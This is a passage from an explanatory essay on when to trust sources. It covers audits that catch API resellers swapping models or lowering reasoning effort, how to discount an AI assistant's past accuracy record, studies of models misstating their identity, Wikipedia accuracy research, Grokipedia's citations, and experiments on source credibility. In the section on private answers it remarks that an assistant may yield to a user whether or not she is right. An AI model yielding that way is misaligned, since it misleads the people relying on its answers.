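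Resellers can also lower quality without replacing the model. Many recent models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they reason before answering. In *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) devised a way to check this setting without access to the official service. They sent a reseller the same puzzle twice, once at the effort they had paid for and once at a lower effort, in random order. If the reseller secretly treats both requests alike, either answer is equally likely to be the better one, and the chance that the paid-for effort gives the better answer seven times in a row is (1/2)⁷, or about 0.8%. A long run of such results is therefore strong evidence that the reseller is applying the setting.

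Of 89 such audits at seven resellers, 20 found no reliable advantage for the higher setting. The service seemed to have lowered the effort in nine of these and raised it on the cheaper requests in the other eleven, which can increase a customer's bill. One reseller passed all 20 of its audits. On one set of puzzles, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at the higher setting scored 0.94 through that reseller and 0.07 through another.

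The same researchers found some drift even on a channel that forwarded requests unchanged. The accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash at low effort ranged from 0.71 to 0.87 on four dates about two weeks apart. Each audit of that model used only a few dozen pairs of questions, so chance may explain part of the range.

A provider trying to avoid detection could substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test that measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. When a tenth of 200 answers came from the main substitute, the test detected the substitution between 33% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and settings. In one setting, it never detected an older release of the same model. The company made these mixtures itself, so the results don't show how often partial substitution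 happens in practice.

None of these audits shows that a leading company's own app secretly runs another company's model. The audits matter more to someone using a small developer's medical app, who may not know which model produces its answers. Published test results for the model it advertises would be weak evidence about that app.

### How much to discount an old record

A user can combine a rate of change with an old test result. Suppose an assistant's record gave it an expected accuracy of 0.94 six months ago, and she has heard nothing since. If changes occur at random at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance of none in *t* years is e^(−*rt*). At Chauvin and colleagues' average rate, the chance of no change in six months is

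e^(−0.86 × 0.5) ≈ 0.65.

She must also decide what to expect of the system if it has changed. Suppose she assumes 0.80, because she knows little about the new version and most assistants she has read about do worse than 0.94. Her expected accuracy is then

0.65 × 0.94 + 0.35 × 0.80 ≈ 0.89.

The table repeats the calculation for other periods and rates. The lowest rate is 0.43, which OpenAI's clean record does not rule out, and the highest is Fireworks's.

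| Changes per year | After one month | After six months | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 2.2 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

The assumed accuracy of 0.80 for a changed system affects the answer as much as the rate does, and none of the monitoring supports it. Most changes may be harmless, and companies generally intend new versions to be improvements. If she expects 0.92 from a changed system, the six-month figure is 0.93. If she expects 0.96, the figure is 0.95, and the old record slightly understates the assistant's accuracy. If she fears a drop to 0.37, like the one at the three resellers, the figure is 0.74.

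The calculation also assumes that every endpoint changes at the same rate, but 160 of the 189 showed no change while being monitored. If half of all endpoints never changed and the other half changed 1.72 times a year, the average rate would still be 0.86 changes a year. But the chance that a randomly chosen endpoint stays the same for six months would be (1 + e^(−0.86))/2, or about 0.71, and the expected accuracy would be 0.90.

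Knowing whether the system has been updated helps her more than any of these refinements. If she learns that the company has replaced the model, she should lower her estimate to the accuracy she expects of a changed system. If she learns that the company has changed nothing, she can return to 0.94. Someone who acts on an answer only if its expected accuracy is at least 0.90 would not act at 0.89, but she would if she knew that nothing had changed.

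Partial substitution does less harm on average. If a reseller sends one question in ten to a system with an accuracy of 0.80, overall accuracy falls only from 0.94 to about 0.93. But a person whose question goes to the weaker system still gets an answer with the lower accuracy, and she cannot tell that this has happened.

### Sameness by function and performance

Someone might object that a change of weights should not end a record if the assistant does the same job equally well. Andrea Ferrario, a philosopher at the University of Zurich, develops a criterion of this kind in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026). Ferrario starts from Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas's theory that an artefact's identity depends on its purpose and on the standards people apply to it, rather than on its parts. On this theory, a ship could remain the same ship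 after its owners had replaced every plank.

Ferrario describes an AI system by its function, its trustworthiness profile and its trustworthiness level. The profile is the requirements the system must meet in its intended setting, such as accuracy, robustness and fairness. The level is a single measure of how well the system meets them at a given time. A system persists from one time to another if its function, profile and level are the same at both. Two systems count as the same at a given time if they match in all three.

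Ferrario illustrates this with a hospital system that sorts emergency patients by priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, and the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month, adds fairness rules and changes how the system explains its decisions. Its accuracy stays stable, but doctors find that its explanations no longer help them talk to patients' families, and some stop trusting it. The provider insists that it is the same system. Unless the provider had planned for such changes from the beginning, it probably is not the same system by Ferrario's criterion, because its profile has changed.

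Ferrario suggests dividing performance into a few broad levels, so that a system remains the same one after a slight fall in accuracy but not after its performance crosses into another level. The woman's assistant could therefore remain the same system after all its weights were replaced. It could also stop being the same system while its weights stayed unchanged, for instance if new drugs made its knowledge badly out of date.

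The European Union's AI Act uses a related idea for high-risk systems, such as those in medical devices and border control. Before providers sell such a system, they must show in an assessment that it meets the Act's requirements. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in that assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The law then treats the result as a new AI system that needs a new assessment.

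Ferrario points out that the Act does not define an overall level of trustworthiness or provide a test for whether two systems on the market are the same. The missing test matters if a company sells one system under several names, because regulators have to decide whether evidence about one version applies to the others. Intended purpose is also hard to apply to a general assistant. If the assistant's purpose is to answer questions, hardly any update will change that purpose.

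The woman cannot use Ferrario's criterion to decide whether to rely on an old record. To judge whether the assistant is the same system as in March, she would have to measure its trustworthiness level in June. Ferrario's checklist for auditors includes current measured levels. Once she has the June measurement, she no longer needs to project the old result, so she does not need to judge whether the system is the same.

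The criterion would be easier to apply without the level, but it would not protect her. The resellers in the study of shadow APIs offered a service with the same function as Google's and, presumably, the same promises, but it was less than half as accurate on medical questions. Even the full criterion might not give her what she needs, because the level combines several qualities and Ferrario allows a temporary fall in one if the others stay high. An assistant could therefore count as the same system while giving worse answers about drug interactions.

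To rely on a system's past record without retesting its accuracy, a user needs some other evidence that the system is still the same, and that evidence must make similar accuracy likely. Unchanged weights, prompts and reasoning effort meet this requirement because they produce the answers. The test with the letter "x" checks for changes in them, but it doesn't measure how accurate the system was to begin with. The drawback of this stricter standard is that it rules out good records after harmless updates.

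But a fresh test can be small. Suppose the company announces a new model, and the woman treats her expectation of 0.80 as equivalent to having seen eight of ten earlier questions answered correctly. If a tester then asks 20 new questions about medicines and the assistant gets 19 right, her expected accuracy becomes (8 + 19)/(10 + 20), or 0.90. Ferrario's criterion is more useful for deciding which changes should trigger such a test, which is close to his purpose.

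### Asking the assistant what it is

A user who asks an assistant which model it is will usually learn the model's family but may not learn the exact model. In one test in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models correctly named their family, such as Claude or Gemini, in 314 of 320 trials. None gave its exact model name, which a user needs to look up the right test results.

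In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked open models who they were, 500 times each, and reached a similar conclusion. The models could name their family and developer, but they were right less than 5% of the time when asked about their size or whether the provider had compressed them to save money. When the researchers added a sentence to the system prompt telling models from other companies that they were Meta's LLaMA, the models identified themselves correctly far less often, though some occasionally contradicted the instruction.

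Models misidentify themselves more often when asked indirectly. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, hid questions about identity inside stories, puzzles and pictures, and followed up if a model was evasive. Across 16 models, the share of conversations in which a model plainly claimed a false identity ranged from 0% to 82%. Newer versions often did better. Between two releases, Kimi's rate fell from 61% to 11%, and Qwen's from 74% to 14%. One possible reason for the mistakes is that developers train some models on the output of others, and the new model picks up the old one's name along with its knowledge. Krishna and Jain designed their prompts to cause errors, and they expect models to do adequately when asked directly, so their figures do not measure how often ordinary users get a false answer.

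The woman might instead paste in the answer she received in March and ask whether the assistant wrote it. Its reply would be weak evidence. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models asked which model had written a text were correct about 10% of the time, no better than guessing, and only four or five of them ever named themselves. If the assistant says it wrote the old answer, it is probably responding to her suggestion rather than recognising its own work.

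Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, offers a general explanation of why such statements are weak evidence. A machine's report about itself is evidence for what it says only if the report is about the machine that produces it and the state it describes helps to cause the report. Šekrst studied what small models say about being conscious. Standard denials of consciousness were almost absent from the text the models first learned from, but common in the much smaller set of example conversations that developers chose for later training. The models had learned what to say from those examples, so their denials were no better as evidence than claims to be conscious would have been.

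The same conditions apply to an assistant's claims about its identity. It may say "I" without making clear whether it means the character, the model or the current conversation. It would probably tell the woman that it is the same assistant she used in March even if the company had replaced the model in April, since both models would have learned to use the same name. If the company puts the correct, precise version number in the system prompt and updates it with every release, the assistant's answer about its version would depend on which one was running, but the woman would be relying on the company to have labelled it correctly.

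## How accurate are anonymous and collaborative sources?

Wikipedia's readers seldom know who wrote what they are reading, yet they have relied on the site for more than twenty years. Anyone can edit most articles without giving a name, and nobody verifies the credentials that editors claim. If a source needed identifiable authors to be accurate, Wikipedia would be full of mistakes. Researchers have tested its accuracy many times, usually by asking experts to look for errors.

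### Nature's comparison with Britannica

The science journal Nature published the best-known test of Wikipedia's accuracy in December 2005. Its news staff took entries on 50 scientific subjects from the websites of Wikipedia and Encyclopædia Britannica and sent each pair to an expert without revealing which entry came from which site. The 42 usable reviews listed 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about 3.9 and 2.9 per entry. The reviewers found four serious errors, such as misinterpretations of important concepts, in each encyclopedia.

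*Nature study measures Wikipedia against Britannica*, an article in the Signpost, the newspaper that Wikipedia's editors run, reports that Britannica did better on 22 subjects, Wikipedia did better on 10, and the two tied on 10. If they were equally accurate, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in twenty, so the result is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that Britannica was more accurate.

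Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) called for a full retraction of Nature's comparison with Wikipedia. One reviewer had seen only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids, and Nature had counted material from the rest of the article as missing. Another had received passages from two articles, joined by words that Britannica had not written. Some texts came from a yearbook or a student encyclopedia. Nature had also accepted its reviewers' claims without checking them, including one that wrongly accused Britannica of misspelling the Italian town of Crotone. Britannica also objected to the headline's claim that Wikipedia "comes close", since Wikipedia had a third more errors.

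Nature (2006) refused to retract the article. It said it had compared the two websites, and that the yearbook and student articles came from Britannica's site. It added that it had shortened some Wikipedia entries too, and that reviewers who did not know the source had no reason to be harder on either side. This reply answers the complaint about unchecked claims well, but it is weaker on the excerpts, because shortening an article can make it seem to omit things it covers. That is unfair to whichever encyclopedia loses more text.

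Nature added that Britannica had disputed fewer than half of the reviewers' points. Even if Britannica was right about all of those, at least 62 of its 123 errors would remain, and Wikipedia would have had up to 2.6 times as many. But if someone had disputed Wikipedia's 162 errors with equal determination, some of those would probably have been dismissed too. Britannica was therefore probably more accurate on science in 2005, but by an uncertain margin.

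### Later comparisons by subject

Researchers have since repeated the test with larger samples. Hill and Shaw (2020) reviewed this work in 2019 and concluded, in *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History*, that Wikipedia has typically come to surpass general encyclopedias such as Britannica. libfocus (2012) describes a pilot study by the company Epic and Oxford University in which experts rated articles in several languages for accuracy, references, style and other qualities. Wikipedia scored well against rival encyclopedias on most of these measures.

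Results vary by subject. *Comparison of Wikipedia and other encyclopedias for accuracy, breadth, and depth* (Rector, 2008) checked nine history articles. George Bragues compared Wikipedia's articles on seven Western philosophers with the themes that four reference works agreed on. *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* (Kräenbring, Monzon Penza and colleagues, 2014) compared Wikipedia with pharmacology textbooks. *A comparison of the content and primary literature support* (Hunter, Lee and Persaud, 2018) compared it with Lexicomp, a paid database for doctors and pharmacists.

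| Subject | Sample | Wikipedia | Comparison source |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 9 articles | 80% accurate | 95–96% accurate |
| Philosophers | 7 articles | No errors, 52% of themes covered | Used as the standard |
| Drugs, German edition | 100 drugs | 99.7% accurate, 83.8% complete | Used as the standard |
| Drugs, English edition | 50 drugs | Similar accuracy, 93.1% complete | Used as the standard |
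| Common medicines | 5 drugs, 80 points | 42.5% of points covered | 95% of points covered |

Wikipedia's main weakness was leaving things out, except in history, where the sample was very small. The 99.7% figure is limited because Kräenbring and colleagues checked only facts that appeared in both of their textbooks, so they would not have counted a false claim about something the textbooks did not mention. Hunter and colleagues looked beyond the reference works and found support in published research for all seven side effects that only Wikipedia listed, and for 191 of the 302 that only Lexicomp listed. Seven is a small number, but the result suggests that Wikipedia's editors had been selective rather than careless.

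Omissions matter to the woman with the headache. Kräenbring and colleagues grouped drug interactions with information on how the body processes a drug, and this was the least complete category, at 68% in German and 87.2% in English. Suppose that one pair of drugs in five is dangerous, that Wikipedia mentions 87.2% of the dangerous pairs, and that it never warns against a safe one. If an article doesn't mention a pair, the probability that the pair is dangerous is

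0.2 × 0.128/(0.2 × 0.128 + 0.8) ≈ 0.03.

At 68%, the probability is about 0.07. Both are well below the original 0.2, so the lack of a warning is some evidence of safety. But a chance of 3% to 7% is still high when the danger is a serious bleed. She can rely much more on a warning that the article does contain.

Comparing the number of errors per article can also mislead when the articles differ in length. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025), a guide to studying Wikipedia's neutrality, points out that the site's articles on American politics are on average considerably longer than Britannica's and cover many more topics. For example, a 2,000-word article with four errors has more errors than a 1,000-word article with three, but fewer per word.

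A more recent study checked Wikipedia against itself instead of an outside standard. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) took 700 random statements from the English Wikipedia of November 2024 and used an AI system to search the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions. The system flagged 44 statements, and people confirmed 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate is probably between 1.6% and 5.0%, or higher if the system missed some contradictions. Contradictions were most common in history and much rarer in mathematics, and many involved dates. For example, one article said that a French duke received his title in 1515, but a table elsewhere dated this to the year of his birth, 23 years earlier.

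The study shows that the encyclopedia regularly contradicts itself on matters of fact. The rate of contradiction is not an error rate, though, because the sampled statement in a conflicting pair may be the true one, and a mistake repeated in every article produces no conflict.

### Whether anonymous editors write worse text

An encyclopedia could be accurate overall because its registered editors correct the anonymous ones' mistakes. Anthony, Smith and Williamson (2009), in *Reputation and Reliability in Collective Goods*, compared the two groups on the French and Dutch Wikipedias. They sampled 7,058 contributors, about half with usernames and half known only by an internet address, and measured how much of each person's text remained in March 2005. Most usernames hide who the editor is, so the study mainly compared pseudonymous writers with anonymous ones.

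Of the text anonymous editors wrote, 74% survived, compared with 70% for registered editors. After the researchers adjusted for language, article size and edit size, the difference was clearest among people who had edited only once, with 74% surviving for anonymous editors and 68% for registered ones. Among people who had edited more than once, registered editors were ahead by 73% to 71%, a difference that could be due to chance. Survival rose with experience up to a point for registered editors and fell with experience for anonymous ones. The researchers called the anonymous one-time editors "Good Samaritans" and suggested that some were experts who had noticed a mistake in their own field.

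The way they measured survival favours small edits, however. For each contributor they calculated

*R* = Σ*Cⱼ* / Σ*Tⱼ*,

where *Tⱼ* is the length of the current version of article *j*, and *Cⱼ* is the number of characters in it that also appeared in the version the contributor submitted. Wikipedia's software saves a whole article with every edit, so *Cⱼ* includes text the contributor merely left alone. Suppose someone corrects a comma in an article of 4,000 characters, and later editors replace 1,000 of them without changing its length. She scores 75%, the same as the person who wrote the entire article.

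Anonymous editors did make smaller changes, typically adding about 49 characters at a time compared with 148 for registered editors. Adjusting for size helps, but it doesn't separate factual corrections from punctuation fixes. Survival is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, since a false sentence may last because nobody reads the article, and a true one may be removed in a political quarrel. All the factors the researchers took into account, including registration, explained only about 8% of the variation in survival. Their results give no reason to dismiss an edit because its author is anonymous, but they don't show that anonymous editors are more accurate.

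### How long false edits last

IBM researchers who studied Wikipedia's edits in 2003 found that other editors usually repaired vandalism so quickly that most readers would never see it. Volunteers watch lists of recent changes, and software now reverses the most obvious damage.

Typical repair times can still mislead about which false edits readers see. Suppose that editors remove 95 of every 100 false edits after five minutes, and the other five after 100 days. The 95 are visible for a total of 475 minutes, and the other five for 720,000. If readers arrive at a steady rate, more than 99.9% of those who see a false edit see one of the five that lasted.

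In the most famous example, the journalist John Seigenthaler's Wikipedia biography falsely linked him to the Kennedy assassinations for about four months in 2005. The claim was written in the same sober style as the rest of the article, which made it much harder for editors to spot than an obscene joke.

Outdated information is even harder to notice, because an article can become wrong without anyone editing it. In 2014, researchers writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* checked Wikipedia's pages on 22 prescription drugs for new safety warnings from the American drug regulator. Editors added the warning to 41% of the pages within two weeks and to another 23% later. The other 36% still lacked it after more than a year.

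Signed publications can preserve mistakes for even longer. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025), a defence of the encyclopedia, describes the case of "Dr. O. Uplavici", whom medical writers cited for 50 years. In 1887 Jaroslav Hlava published an article in Czech called "O úplavici" ("About Dysentery"), and the journal left out his name. Later writers mistook the title for the author's name, so they gave their readers the name of a person who did not exist.

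### What philosophers made of Wikipedia

According to Ross's *Philosophers analyze Wikipedia*, Tollefsen's *Wikipedia and the Epistemology of Testimony* concludes that whether Wikipedia itself is the speaker depends on the entry. A mature article, which many editors have agreed on and meets the community's standards, may be group testimony. Other articles are better seen as the testimony of their main authors. Tollefsen says Wikipedia's readers have to trust "not the man, but the system". She compares Wikipedia as a whole to a child, whose statements adults should examine more carefully than those of other adults.

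Few Wikipedia articles have passed the site's own tests of maturity. *Closing the computational biology ‘knowledge gap’* reports that 0.5% have passed internal review as "good articles" and 0.1% as "featured articles", the higher grade. Readers can look up an article's grade and adjust their trust accordingly. Tollefsen was also writing in 2009, and Wikipedia may have matured since then. The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson argued in 2023 that it had become much more reliable as its community interpreted the neutrality rule more strictly and editors who favoured fringe theories left.

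P. D. Magnus examined five common ways of judging online sources and found that all of them fail to some extent on Wikipedia. For example, clumsy writing on an ordinary website can be a sign that the author is careless, but on Wikipedia a volunteer who knows nothing about the subject may tidy up the prose without correcting the errors. Magnus thinks readers should learn to look beyond the current version of an article.

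K. Brad Wray doubts that Wikipedia has anything like the incentives that keep scientists careful. Scientists submit their work to peer review and lose standing when they get things wrong, whereas Wikipedia's editors face few consequences. He also complains of a "puckish culture" of gossip and practical jokes, and suggests that delaying the appearance of edits by some months might discourage it, but this would delay corrections too. The drug studies also count against Wray, since comparison with textbooks revealed very few errors even though the editors had little to lose. His argument explains the missing safety warnings better, because no editor loses standing when nobody updates a page.

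In *The Authority of Wikipedia*, Jean Goodwin looks for a reason to consult Wikipedia that does not depend on what its editors know. She rejects three better-known reasons. Readers cannot assess the editors' expertise. One well-respected editor, who claimed to be a professor of theology, turned out to be a 24-year-old who had left community college without a degree. Readers also cannot assume that an article combines the wisdom of a crowd, because the last person to edit it may have replaced everything. And they can seldom check it against their own experience, since they usually consult it about things they don't know.

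Goodwin appeals instead to the editors' visible effort. They do an enormous amount of unpaid work, argue at length over policy and organise patrols against vandals. She compares readers' trust in them to a customer's trust in a bank, which rests on contracts, courts and government guarantees rather than on the banker's knowledge. She acknowledges that passion can mislead, and that she would not consult equally devoted editors whose articles came from secret books of wisdom. The editors' devotion is a reason to expect accuracy only because they have committed themselves to published sources that others can check.

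Goodwin also notes that a good reason to consult an article is not yet a good reason to believe every sentence in it. The record she rejected is a better guide to what to believe than she suggests. She based her doubts about it on early tests and on the difficulty of checking articles for oneself, but independent experts have since done much of that checking.

### What keeps the errors down

Wikipedia saves every version of every article, so an editor can undo an hour of vandalism in a few seconds. Readers can check a claim against its citation without knowing who added it, and other editors can remove a claim that its source does not support. When editors disagree, they can argue on the article's public talk page, and administrators can lock the article or block an editor who keeps disrupting it.

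All of this depends on people checking the articles. The German drug articles that Kräenbring and colleagues studied had each received an average of 263 edits from 143 editors, of whom 51 were anonymous and 19 were automated programs. Studies have found that political articles with more contributors tend to be more neutral. Feng Shi and colleagues examined almost 233,000 articles on politics, social issues and science, and found that those with more politically divided editors tended to be of higher quality.

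These findings do not prove that more editors make an article better, because popular subjects may also have better sources. But the errors that remain are consistent with the idea that more editors help. Obvious vandalism disappears quickly, since anyone can recognise it. Contradictions between articles last longer, probably because an editor normally works on one article at a time. When Semnani and colleagues gave eight experienced editors a tool that searched for contradictions across the whole site, the editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour than with ordinary search engines and chatbots.

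An article that few people visit has few readers to correct it. Hill and Shaw cite research on "underproduced" topics, whose articles are worse than readers' interest in them would warrant. A reader should therefore trust a long-standing article on a common drug more than a new one on an obscure supplement, even if she can't identify the author of either.

### Community Notes and Grokipedia

On the social network X, volunteers writing under aliases propose short "Community Notes" that add context to misleading posts. X shows a note to everyone only when raters who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. In a 2024 research letter in the medical journal *JAMA*, Matthew Allen and colleagues judged about 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. This is strong evidence that people without public names can write reliable corrections under a suitable rule.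 The study does not show how often false posts receive a note, because it assessed only notes. Waiting for raters who usually disagree to reach agreement can also hold back accurate notes.

Elon Musk's company xAI launched the online encyclopedia Grokipedia on 27 October 2025. xAI's model, Grok, writes and revises the articles and selects their citations, work that volunteers do on Wikipedia. Readers can suggest corrections but cannot edit the text. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) found in *What did Elon change?* that much of the early content was highly derivative of Wikipedia, so a reader who found the same claim in both encyclopedias would often have had only one source for it.

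The citations differed much more than the text. Grokipedia cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted or consider generally unreliable, with dozens of links to sites such as the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site Infowars.

In *Epistemic Substitution*, Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2025) have since updated the comparison with articles collected in September 2026. They classified nearly 600,000 citations in 1,000 pairs of articles on the same subjects, chosen from those Wikipedia's editors had revised most often. Grokipedia cited proportionally less academic work and journalism than Wikipedia, and more user-generated content and publications from advocacy groups and think tanks. The researchers stress that these categories describe types of source, not their quality.

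Earlier, Triedman and Mantzarlis found more academic and government sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites than among Wikipedia's. Both results can be true, because a few large academic sites can rank highly even if academic work makes up a small share of all citations. Grokipedia also changed between the two studies. *Epistemic Substitution* cites other work that found that about a third of Grokipedia's entries closely resembled Wikipedia's, while the rest were longer rewrites with fewer references per word.

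None of these researchers had experts count the errors in matched articles, as Nature did in 2005, so their results do not establish which encyclopedia is more accurate. But the results do give a reader less reason to accept an unfamiliar claim in Grokipedia just because it has a footnote. She would need to check what kind of source the footnote cites and whether that source supports the claim. Wikipedia's readers should check this too, but another reader may already have done so and removed a bad citation.

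### What an assistant's private answer has and lacks

An assistant's citations are as useful as Wikipedia's when they link to real pages that support its answer. The user can also dispute the answer, but the assistant may give way whether or not she is right, and no third person sees the argument or settles it. She can save the conversation and show it to her doctor, but the answer has no public history showing who changed it, when, and why.

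An assistant's answer mainly lacks other readers who could correct it for everyone. Suppose 10,000 people visit an encyclopedia entry containing a false sentence, and one reader in 1,000 would notice and correct the mistake. On average, about 1,000 people read the false sentence before somebody fixes it, and the other 9,000 get the right information. If 10,000 people instead receive the same false claim from an assistant in separate conversations, about ten notice the mistake. Each can correct it in her own conversation, but the other 9,990 have no way of learning about the correction.

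Companies can make up for some of this. If those ten users report the mistake and the company acts on their reports, later users benefit. But the company decides which reports to investigate and seldom notifies people who have already received the wrong answer. Users of an assistant that checks Wikipedia before replying also benefit from editors' corrections there, provided the assistant reports the article accurately.

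The woman with the headache can do something similar. If she asks her assistant for the source of its warning about ibuprofen and reads that page, she relies on a text that thousands of other people may have seen and had the chance to correct.

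## How do people respond to unnamed, collective and machine sources?

Psychologists and political scientists have run many experiments on whether people believe unsigned sources, which is a separate question from whether those sources are accurate. Most of these experiments keep the words the same, change who seems to be speaking, and measure how much people's beliefs change.

People can trust a source too much or too little overall, and they can fail to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 answers right. A user who gives every answer an 80% chance of being right has the correct amount of trust overall, but she can't tell which 20 answers to avoid. Another user gives the right answers a 95% chance and the wrong ones 65%. She trusts the assistant too much on average, but she knows which answers to check. Researchers call this ability discernment.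 An experiment that shows only that a label lowers trust tells us about attitudes, not whether people trusted the source too much beforehand.

### Unnamed sources in the news

Americans mostly accept unnamed sources, within limits. In a survey of 10,300 adults reported in Pew Research Center's *Most Americans see a place for anonymous sources in news stories* (2020), 82% thought journalists could sometimes use such sources, including 67% who thought so only in special cases. Sixty-eight percent said that an unnamed source had at least some influence on whether they found a story credible. Among Republicans, 31% said it had a great deal of influence, compared with 13% of Democrats. In another Pew survey, reprinted in AllSides' *What makes a news story trustworthy?*, 88% said the organisation that publishes a story was at least somewhat important to its trustworthiness, and 86% said the same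 of the sources it cites.

These answers are close to Goldberg's view that readers may believe an unnamed official if a reputable editor knows who the official is. But people may not judge stories the way they say they do, and experiments on unnamed sources have had mixed results. Ron Smith found in 2007 that readers thought whistle-blower stories credible whatever the sourcing, but trusted personal allegations less when the source was unnamed. Miglena Sternadori and Esther Thorson concluded in 2009 that unnamed sources harmed the credibility of all the stories they tested.

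In a 2019 experiment, Duncan, Culver and colleagues varied whether a political story named its source, whether it quoted the source directly, and how the source was connected to the politics of the story. Each feature had little or no effect by itself, but together they discernibly changed credibility. Such features could reasonably matter more in combination, because an unnamed source has little to lose by misleading readers, and this matters more when a political stake gives the source a motive to do so.

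Readers may care more about the kind of source than its name. The Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *Study* (2025) describes an online experiment in which 1,210 Americans read the same news with different attributions. They found it more credible when the journalist cited public records than academic experts, social media or no source. Citing social media made the news no more credible than citing nothing. The preference for records makes sense because another journalist can request the same document and check whether it supports the story. However, a story that misreports a record would gain the same advantage, and the experiment cannot show whether readers would notice the error because it held the facts constant.

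### Anonymous comments and familiar usernames

Goldberg thinks people expect less of anonymous claims, but such claims can still influence them. In a preregistered experiment from 2025, a nationally representative sample of Americans looked at ten Rorschach inkblots and chose one of four descriptions for each. They then repeated the task with the same inkblots, and some of them also read anonymous comments about certain descriptions. The comments influenced up to about half of the participants.

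The researchers chose inkblots because people have no earlier opinions about them. Participants therefore made no mistake and lost nothing by adopting a stranger's view. The result shows that anonymity doesn't prevent influence, but it is weak evidence that people would give up a well-founded belief about a medicine. Researchers at the University of Exeter studied comments on more serious subjects in two projects with over 11,000 respondents in five European countries. Comments under posts that challenged gender equality or contained false information affected how people interpreted the posts, even where their opinions were hard to change.

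A much longer experiment tested for 89 weeks how usernames affect voting on comments at a news-sharing site similar to Reddit (MIT Sloan, 2022). Over 6,400 people viewed nearly 350,000 comments by 3,725 commenters, and the site randomly showed or hid the username above each comment for each viewer. These identity cues accounted for up to 61% of the variation in voting. Viewers who could see the name also voted faster. Commenters with good reputations gained votes when their names were visible, and those with poor reputations lost them.

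These viewers used a stable identity to connect a commenter's past statements with the present one, as the woman does with her pharmacist. But the record that a pseudonym lets readers keep may not be a good guide to accuracy. The viewers relied on earlier votes, which measure popularity and only partly reflect accuracy. They also tended to favour people who had voted for them before, which is no reason to think a comment true.

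### A broadcaster's name on a WhatsApp message

Institutional names are supposed to be better evidence, because an organisation such as the BBC has editors and a reputation to protect. Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025), in *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, tested what happens when somebody else uses such a name. They asked 2,580 British WhatsApp users to imagine that a person they knew had forwarded a message about climate change or voter identification laws. The message was either true or false, and it either named no source or carried the BBC News logo and a link. Participants rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 4 (definitely true), with 2 meaning "not sure".

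| Message | No source | Attributed to BBC News | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1.84 | 2.01 | 0.17 |
| False | 1.65 | 1.89 | 0.24 |

The name slightly raised belief in both kinds of message. It explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings, and the average participant remained close to "not sure" even when the BBC's logo was shown. It also made people less likely to say they would ask the sender for more information; that rating fell from 1.78 to 1.55 on a similar scale. It had no detectable effect on whether they planned to check the message online.

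The experiment by Vaccari and colleagues was too imprecise to show whether the BBC's name made people worse at telling true messages from false ones, but it gives no sign that the name made them better. Participants rated true messages 0.19 higher than false ones without the BBC's name, and 0.125 higher with it. Vaccari and colleagues emphasise that people responded similarly to true and false BBC messages, and that the difference was not statistically significant. This is weaker evidence of harm than it sounds, because the published margins of error put the difference only just short of the usual threshold for significance.

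The participants may have reasoned well, since they couldn't know that someone had forged the attribution, and a real BBC report would have deserved more belief than an unsourced message. Suppose that 95% of genuine BBC reports are right and that every forged one is false. If one in ten messages bearing the BBC's name is a forgery, the probability that such a message is true is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. If three in ten are forgeries, it falls to about 0.67. How much trust a brand deserves therefore depends on how easily others can use its name, as well as on how careful its owner is. The same is true when an assistant attributes its answer to the BBC, because the assistant may have misreported the article.

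Well-known brands also have political associations, which makes it hard to tell what people are responding to. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (2022), in *When Do Sources Persuade?*, avoided this by inventing a news outlet, *24hr Nation*, and showing its logo to 2,497 Americans. Some read that it had won an award for independent journalism, and others that it had won a mock "Ignoble Press Award". In the next round, they read that a media watchdog, also invented, had found that the outlet met all nine standards or that it severely violated basic ones.

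The bad reports lowered trust in *24hr Nation* by 0.548 points on a five-point scale, compared with hearing nothing about it. That is a sensible response to evidence about an unfamiliar outlet, and the effect is much larger than most effects of naming a source. About six days after the last report, the effects of the good and bad reports were only half as strong, although participants had learned nothing new to justify the change. The researchers also saw hints that people who had read good things about *24hr Nation* trusted the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and *USA Today* slightly less, although an award for one outlet gives readers hardly any reason to think worse of others.

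Trusting the outlet more did not reliably make its arguments more persuasive. A better reputation seemed to help its editorials on gun control and trade somewhat, but made no detectable difference to one about an unfamiliar employment policy.

### Notes written by strangers

The volunteers who write Community Notes on X have neither public names nor an employer to vouch for them. In 2024, Chiara Drolsbach, Kirill Solovev and Nicolas Pröllochs tested whether people trust these notes. They showed 1,810 Americans misleading and accurate posts with different kinds of fact-check. Participants on both sides of politics trusted Community Notes more than simple flags that marked a post as misleading. The notes also helped them identify the misleading posts.

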